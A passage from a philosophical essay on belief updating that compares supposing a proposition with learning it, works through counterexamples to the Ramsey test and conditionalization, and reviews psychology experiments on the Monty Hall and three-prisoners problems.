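Lewis used the same idea in his 1986 postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*. He had adopted Frank Jackson's view that a speaker who says "if U, V" signals that her claim is *robust*, so that a listener can rely on it even if he believes U. Lewis noticed that "robust" can mean either that the claim's probability is high conditional on U or that its probability would stay high if the speaker learned U. His example is "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it." Lewis reasoned that if the KGB could install an agent as president, it could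 surely control the news as well, so the probability of his never believing it was high, both unconditionally and given U. But if he had learned U, he would have believed it, so that probability would not have stayed high.

This defence of conditionalization succeeds. But it means that P(V given U) measures only how probable V is on the supposition that U, unless learning U would bring no other relevant information. Lewis thought we really want to know whether a claim would survive our learning U. He also thought it hard to judge what else we would learn, because there are so many ways to learn something. So he called the conditional probability a fallible guide, "but pretty good most of the time".

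The guide leaves out how Anna learns that Ben is deceiving her, which can affect her credence that he is a skilful liar. If she catches him, that credence should fall from 0.9 to 0.45. If he confesses, and a skilful liar is as likely to confess as a clumsy one, it should stay at 0.9. She can say today how likely he is to be skilful if he is deceiving her, but she can't say what she should think when she learns of the deception until she knows how she will learn of it. But her credence that she will never find out should be 0 however she learns of it. She needs no protocol for that, because it follows from her having learned U.

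The example is awkward for Zendejas Medina's defence of plain conditionalization for people who learn U without learning that they have learned it. If Anna were such a person, she would learn that Ben is deceiving her and be 0.9 confident that she would never find out. A defender can reply that anyone who asked herself whether she had found out would notice that she had. But she would then have learned that she has learned U, so the defence would no longer apply to her.

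In *Tenable conditionals*, Williams suggests a more general treatment. He argues that an ideal person may not be able to have U alone as her total information, since she must also keep her beliefs in line with her beliefs about those beliefs. So he proposes that she change her credences as little as possible while becoming certain of U and meeting this requirement. If the requirement makes Anna certain that she has found out, only the third of her states survives, and her credence in V is 0, as it should be. But minimal change, which gave an odd answer in the Judy Benjamin case, does not settle whether Anna caught Ben or heard his confession, so she would still have to include that in her evidence.

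The figure of 0.9 is still useful. Soria Ruiz observes that an employee whose coworkers hate him will probably carry on as before, but may quit if he *learns* that they do. If Anna is deciding whether to lend Ben money, she should consider what will happen if he is deceiving her, including the likely case in which she never finds out, so she needs the probability given U. If she wants to decide in advance what to do if she discovers a deception, she needs the probability given that she discovers it. A bet that Anna will never find out, with her money back if Ben is honest, has a fair price of 0.9 for a prize of 1, but nobody could settle it in her lifetime without revealing the deception to her.

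### Five heads and a doubtful guide

Other proposed counterexamples to the Ramsey test don't challenge the link between conditional probability and learning. In *Against the Ramsey test*, Morton (2004) imagines a coin that you have never seen. If it lands heads five times in a row, you will suspect that it is biased and think that a sixth head is very likely. Yet you don't now accept "If it lands heads five times, it will land heads a sixth time." Morton concludes that a conditional can be unacceptable even when its consequent is very probable given its antecedent.

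Whether the probability is high depends on how suspicious you were to begin with. Suppose you give probability 1/100 to the coin's having two heads, and otherwise take it to be fair. The probability of five heads is 0.01 + 0.99/32, or about 0.041, and the probability of six is 0.01 + 0.99/64, or about 0.025. So

P(sixth head given five heads) ≈ 0.62.

That probability is well above 1/2, which explains why you would begin to expect heads, but it is too low for outright acceptance. The probability version therefore agrees with Morton's intuition about five heads. He says you would also reject the conditional for twenty heads, because a fair coin can land heads any number of times in a row. But with the same starting credences, the probability of a twenty-first head after twenty heads is about 0.99995, and it is much less clear that people would refuse to say, "If it lands heads twenty times,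 it will do it again."

Morton has a better example with urns. One urn holds 99 black balls and one white ball, and Morton thinks that nobody would say of a ball drawn from it, "If it comes from this urn, it will be black." In the second case, someone picks an urn at random from 100, of which 99 hold only black balls and one holds only white balls. Here we are fairly confident of "If someone draws a ball from it, the ball will be black." The conditional probability is 0.99 in both cases. Morton explains the difference by saying that we accept "if U, V" when we think that learning U would put us in a position to rule out the relevant ways for V to be false. In the first urn, the lone white ball is always one of those ways.

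People may use such sentences this way. They show the same reluctance without an "if". For example, people who are almost sure that a lottery ticket will lose often hesitate to say outright that it will. But this reluctance doesn't affect what one should believe after learning U, because on learning that a ball came from either source, one should be 0.99 confident that it is black. Morton's own account also fails in Anna's case. Learning that Ben is deceiving her would not let her rule out finding out, yet she is right to accept that if he is deceiving her, she will never find out.

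Cantwell, Lindström and Rabinowicz (2017), in *McGee's Counterexample to the Ramsey Test*, give a general description of a case due to the philosopher Vann McGee. A seemingly trustworthy source tells you that U is false, and adds that if U is true, so is V. You accept the conditional. Later you learn that U is true. Since the source was wrong about U, you now have reason to doubt what it said about V too.

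We can put numbers on this with a mountain guide who says, "The bridge is open, but if it's closed, the ferry is running." After listening to him, a hiker has credence 0.9 that he is a real guide and 0.1 that he is making everything up. A real guide would be wrong about the bridge one time in fifty and always right about the ferry, and an impostor would be wrong about each half the time. The probability that the bridge is closed is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.068. The probability that it is closed and the ferry is running is 0.018 + 0.025, or 0.043. Hence

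P(ferry running given bridge closed) = 0.043/0.068 ≈ 0.63.

If the hiker reaches the bridge and finds it closed, her credence that there is a ferry should also be about 0.63. Her conditional probability already reflects the doubts she will then have about the guide, so supposing that the bridge is closed and learning that it is closed lead to the same credence. We are misled because she is 0.975 sure that the guide's conditional won't turn out plainly false, with the bridge closed and no ferry. She is that sure mostly because she expects the bridge to be open.

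Cantwell and colleagues reject the counterexample for a different reason. They argue that one shouldn't carry doubts over from one claim to the other when the source has hedged. This is plausible for a guide who mentions the ferry because he isn't sure about the bridge. If a real guide who hedged this way would be wrong about the bridge one time in five, finding it closed would be much weaker evidence that he was an impostor. The probability of a ferry given a closed bridge would then be 0.205/0.23, or about 0.89.

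### "It is now Monday"

Moore's sentence can become false because someone learns it, but other sentences change their truth value because time passes. Late on Sunday night, Anna is certain that it is Sunday. At midnight she learns that it is Monday. She can't condition on this, because she was certain that it was false. Bradley argues in *Self-Locating Belief and Updating on Learning* that there is a more basic problem than her certainty, because conditionalization narrows down a fixed set of possibilities, and the truth about what day it is changes.

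Schoenfield had suggested that metaconditionalization solves the problem, so that Anna should condition on having learned that it is Monday. Bradley objects that if this means she learned it *today*, it implies that today is Monday, and nothing has removed her old belief that today is Sunday. If it means only that she learned it at some time, it can leave out evidence she needs, as in one of Schoenfield's own examples. A sleeper wakes ten times, forgetting each waking before the next, and meets either a fairy or a demon each time. If she was blessed at birth, she meets nine fairies and one demon, and if she was cursed, one fairy and nine demons. She starts with credence 1/2 in each. When she meets a fairy, her credence that she was blessed should rise to 9/10. But she was certain all along that she would meet a fairy on some waking, so conditioning on that leaves her at 1/2. Bradley accepts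 that conditionalization gives the right answer *within* a day, because once awake she can condition on "I see a fairy today" and reach 9/10. But it has no rule for carrying her credences from one day to the next.

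## How people judge when they suppose and when they learn

Most propositions are less troublesome than Anna's suspicion that Ben is deceiving her. If learning U would bring no other relevant information, a person who conditionalizes should have the same credence in V whether she supposes U or learns it. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested whether people's judgments fit this pattern. Their test only compares the numbers people give when supposing and when learning, so it does not depend on whether their conditional probabilities obey the ratio formula.

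In their first experiment, forty Princeton undergraduates watched an experimenter go through five decks of twenty cards, at about half a second a card. Each card had a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. After each deck, the participant shuffled it and drew a card face down. For twenty of the students, the "learners", the experimenter uncovered a randomly chosen half of the card and asked how likely the other half was to show, say, a dog. The other twenty, the "supposers", saw neither half and judged how likely a dog was *supposing* that the square was green. Each supposer answered the same questions as one of the learners. Because the uncovered half was chosen at random, seeing a green square should have had the same effect as conditioning on green.

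The learners' answers differed from the true proportions by 0.09 on average, and the supposers' by 0.16. In a second experiment, with forty new students and more lopsided decks, the average errors were 0.13 and 0.21. In both experiments, the learner was more accurate in 16 of the 20 pairs. The average answer was about 1/2 in every group, but this shows little, because the experimenter chose at random whether to ask about a dog or a duck, or about green or yellow. The average distance of the answers from 1/2 is more informative, and its correct value can be calculated from the make-up of the decks.

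| Average distance from 1/2 | Correct answers | Learners | Supposers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Second experiment, with more lopsided decks | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The learners gave more extreme answers when the decks became more lopsided, but the supposers did not. With the first set of decks, a student who always answered 1/2 would have had an average error of about 0.13, which is lower than the supposers' average error.

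The third experiment was about the 1992 American presidential election. Twenty students watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a swing state, and then judged how likely it was that he had done the same in another. Another twenty supposed the first result instead of learning it, and a control group of twenty judged the second state without hearing about the first. The average answers were 0.64 for the learners, 0.53 for the supposers and 0.51 for the control group, so supposing a result had almost no effect. The learners were also more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.18. The supposers' error was 0.25, the same as if they had always answered 1/2.

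One weakness of the election experiment is that the learners saw a real result in each of five rounds, while the supposers saw none. After the first round, the learners therefore knew more than just the proposition that the supposers were supposing. This extra knowledge can't explain the results of the card experiments, where each round had a new deck.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the supposers may have had trouble imagining how they would judge if they learned the proposition was true. They give the example of someone who discovers lions roaming her neighbourhood, and who might not have been able to say beforehand how probable she would then find other things. They compare this with the difficulty people have in predicting their own feelings. The card results may have a simpler explanation. The students had to remember a deck they had barely seen, and seeing a green square may help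 people recall the green cards better than the word "green" does.

A later experiment avoids the problem of memory. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, told 450 people how many blue and orange balls each of two bags contained. A computer picked a bag by a virtual coin toss and drew a ball from it. One group saw the ball and then judged how likely it was to have come from each bag. A second group made this judgment before seeing the ball, supposing that it was a particular colour, and a third did so for each colour on the same screen.

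People who saw the ball first were wrong by 7.2 percentage points on average. The error was about 4 points larger for those who considered one hypothetical colour and 2.4 points larger for those who considered both. All three groups tended to underreact to the evidence. Aina and colleagues measure this by the power to which people in effect raise the odds that the evidence supports, where 1 is correct. They estimated it at 0.76 for people who had seen the ball and 0.63 for people who considered one hypothetical colour. If a blue ball favours a bag by 4 to 1, the correct credence in that bag is 0.8, and these powers would give about 0.74 and 0.71. Judging both colours together removed the disadvantage when the bags were mirror images, such as 70 percent blue and 30 percent blue, but not when they weren't. Only one of the 38 economists whom Aina and colleagues asked beforehand predicted that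 people who judged both colours in advance would do worse than people who saw the ball.

In both studies, people changed their judgments less when they supposed something than when they learned it, and their judgments were closer to the truth after learning. So people are worse at estimating P(V given U) in advance than at judging V once they have learned U. This is a reason to distrust their estimates of conditional probability, but not to think that their credence in V after learning U should differ from the correct value of P(V given U).

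### The prisoners and the doors

People do much worse when they need to think about a protocol. Baratgin and Politzer (2010), in *Updating*, cite several studies, including Shimojo and Ichikawa's 1989 study of the three prisoners, in which people still answered 1/2 after the experimenter had explained how the warden or host chooses. They also credit Shimojo with describing a common belief behind such answers, that removing one alternative can never make another less probable.

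An example with unequal starting chances shows that this belief is false. Suppose that A and B each have a 1/4 chance of the pardon and C has 1/2. The warden follows the same rule as before, so he names B with probability 1/2 if A has the pardon, and is certain to name B if C has it. After he names B, A's chance is 1/8 divided by 1/8 + 1/2, or 1/5. Learning that B will die therefore makes A slightly less likely to live. The example also refutes the opposite intuition, that A's chance can't change, which is the prisoners' version of the Shaky Solution. Falk (1990), in *Another Look at the Probabilities of the Notorious Three Prisoners*, examined several simple rules for predicting whether news will change a probability, and found that none holds in general. A's chance stays the same only if the warden was as likely to name B if A had the pardon as he was overall. Both probabilities are 1/2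 when the starting chances are equal, but here they are 1/2 and 5/8.

There are many more experiments on Monty Hall. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviews 26 articles and cites research in different cultures in which 79 to 87 percent of people stayed with their first door. Most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize, which does not explain why they prefer to stay. Regret seems to be part of the reason. People expect to feel worse if they lose by switching than if they lose by staying, and more of them switch when a computer has made the first choice.

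Whether a person switches doors in the Monty Hall problem is poor evidence of her credences. Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson (2015), in *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)*, describe a version in which the contestant may exchange her door for *both* of the others, so she doesn't need to infer anything from the host. People made the exchange only 58 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent in the ordinary game. But people also often switch without understanding why they should. With 100 doors, more people switch, but most who do still say that the chances are even. Practice also makes people switch more often, but after about 250 rounds only one player out of 17 could describe the best strategy. Some players who noticed that switching won more often concluded that the computer program was rigged.

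Explaining the host's rule does little by itself, but asking people to take the host's part helps more. Krauss and Wang, in *The Psychology of the Monty Hall Problem*, asked people to imagine being the host and opening a door, and the proportion who could correctly justify switching rose from 3 to 39 percent. They had also made other changes, such as asking for an answer in the form "so many times out of three", so the increase can't all be attributed to the new role. Tubau and Alonso turned the puzzle into a card game between two opponents. Nobody in their study could justify switching in the standard puzzle, but 25 percent could in the card game, and 60 percent could when they first had to list the cards that each player might hold.

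This makes sense, because someone playing the host has to ask what he would do in each case, a question contestants tend to skip. Comparing hosts helps for a similar reason. Idson and colleagues described the usual host and a mean one, who opens a door only if the contestant has picked the car. People gave more correct answers when they saw the two descriptions side by side than when they read them one after the other.

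Burns and Wieth replaced the doors with boxers, much as Miller did with tennis players, so that what the contestant sees clearly depends on which boxer is better. Even in the version where participants did best, only about half switched, and fewer than a fifth gave the right probabilities.

### News that the situation has changed

Baratgin and Politzer think that most people who say 1/2 are answering a different question. They borrow a distinction from computer science between *focusing*, in which we learn more about a fixed situation, and *updating*, in which we learn that the situation has changed. ("Updating" usually has a broader sense, covering any change of credence.) Suppose that a basket holds two bananas, two apples and a pear, and your host picks a fruit at random. If she tells you that it isn't a banana, you focus on the other three fruits, and the chance that she picked the pear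 rises from 1/5 to 1/3. If she instead throws away the bananas before picking, you update, and the chance is again 1/3.

In the fruit example, it makes no difference which way people take the message. Baratgin and Politzer argue that it matters in the Monty Hall problem. The host's message is about a fixed situation, they say, but people treat the opening of door 3 as the start of a new game with two doors, each equally likely to hide the prize.

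They tested this with three tubes, one of which hid a cotton ball. The experimenter explained that he would open an empty tube from the two the participant had not chosen, picking at random if both were empty. Of 23 students, 22 then gave their own tube a probability of 1/2, although questioning afterwards showed that they had understood his rule. Another 24 students heard only that at least one of the other two tubes was empty, which they already knew. Eleven of them still raised their probability from 1/3 to 1/2. Baratgin and Politzer attribute this to people assuming that an experimenter who tells them something expects it to matter.

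In the next experiment, a hundred students met this experimenter and a second one, who said he would open one of the two empty tubes at random, whether or not it was theirs. The second experimenter then opened a tube they had not chosen. He is like Jaeger's host, who opens a door before the contestant has spoken, so the right answer in his case is 1/2. All the students gave this answer for him, but 98 also gave it for the usual experimenter, and 76 judged the two problems to be the same. Only five wrote that the two problems had different answers.

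Baratgin and Politzer then built the host's coin toss into the apparatus. A ball fell through one of three tubes into one of two hidden boxes. The left tube led to the left box, the right tube led to the right box, and the middle tube forked and could send the ball to either. The experimenter uncovered one box to show that it was empty, and asked how likely it was that the ball had come through the middle tube. Of 24 people, most of them researchers or graduate students, 19 correctly answered 1/3, whereas only one had done so in the standard version. When the experimenter instead took away one of the outer tubes, saying that the ball had not fallen through it, all 24 answered 1/2. In a version with starting chances of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, eight of twelve people found the unfamiliar answer of 1/5 when they saw an empty box, compared with one in the standard version.

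These results don't show that 1/2 is right on the second reading. The ball had already fallen when the experimenter took away the tube, so removing it couldn't change where the ball went. He also knew which tube the ball had used. If he chose between the outer tubes by the usual rule, the probability for the middle tube was still 1/3. It would have been 1/2 if he had removed a tube first and then dropped the ball at random down one of the other two.

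In their formal treatment, Baratgin and Politzer reach 1/2 for Monty Hall by supposing that the host can no longer open door 2. This describes a host who opens door 3 whenever he can, and for him 1/2 is correct. They also note that their rule for changed situations is a form of imaging, so the answer depends on which possibilities count as most similar. If door 3's 1/3 is split evenly between the other doors, each ends up with 1/2. If all of it goes to door 2, door 1 stays at 1/3.

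Another explanation for the success with the boxes is that "the left box is empty" and "the right box is empty" form a partition, so people can simply condition on what they see. The apparatus makes the sophisticated space visible, and people reason well about it.

### From the answers people give to the answers they should give

Other evidence does support Baratgin and Politzer's account of what people are thinking. Many of their participants wrote that there were "now only two tubes". Howard and colleagues found that people switched most often when a losing box stayed on the screen with the label "empty", and least often when it vanished. But someone who pictures a fixed game and doesn't consider how likely the host was to open door 3 will also say 1/2. *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach* calls this mistake *likelihood neglect*, and people can make it without thinking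 that the situation has changed.

Which explanation is right affects how harshly we should judge people, because someone who misunderstood the question may still have reasoned well about the question she thought she was asked. But this defence needs independent evidence of how she understood the question, since almost any answer is right on some reading, just as almost any change of credence fits some protocol written afterwards. The defence also doesn't make 1/2 a good credence for a contestant on the actual show, because her reading of the problem doesn't affect how often she wins.

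Experiments of this kind can't show which rule for changing credences is correct, since a large majority may be wrong, but they can show how much to trust an intuition. Philosophers often test a rule by asking whether it gives the answer that seems right, as they do with Judy Benjamin. The students who gave 1/2 for both experimenters had an intuition that did not depend on the protocol, so its strength was no evidence that 1/2 was right in either case.

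The studies of supposing raise a question about the accuracy argument, on which a person should plan to adopt her old P(V given U) if she learns U. The argument assumes that she has such a number and trusts it. Someone who knows that she judges hypothetical evidence poorly has reason to wait until she sees the evidence before settling on a credence. Waiting is consistent with conditionalization if she regards her earlier number as a bad estimate, but it is then harder for her to use that number to check her later one.

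Even a habit that looks like a plain mistake may be correct, depending on how people get their information. In Zhao's *Category-Based Updating* (2014), Miss Marple learns that David, one of four male suspects, has a solid alibi. She remains just as sure that the culprit is a man, so she divides David's probability among the other three men and leaves the women's unchanged. Suppose there are also four women and all eight suspects were equally likely at first. If the alibi would have come to light whichever other suspect was guilty, the probability that the culprit is a man should fall from 1/2 to 3/7. But if an inspector had promised to clear one innocent man, chosen at random, it should stay at 1/2, as Miss Marple judges.
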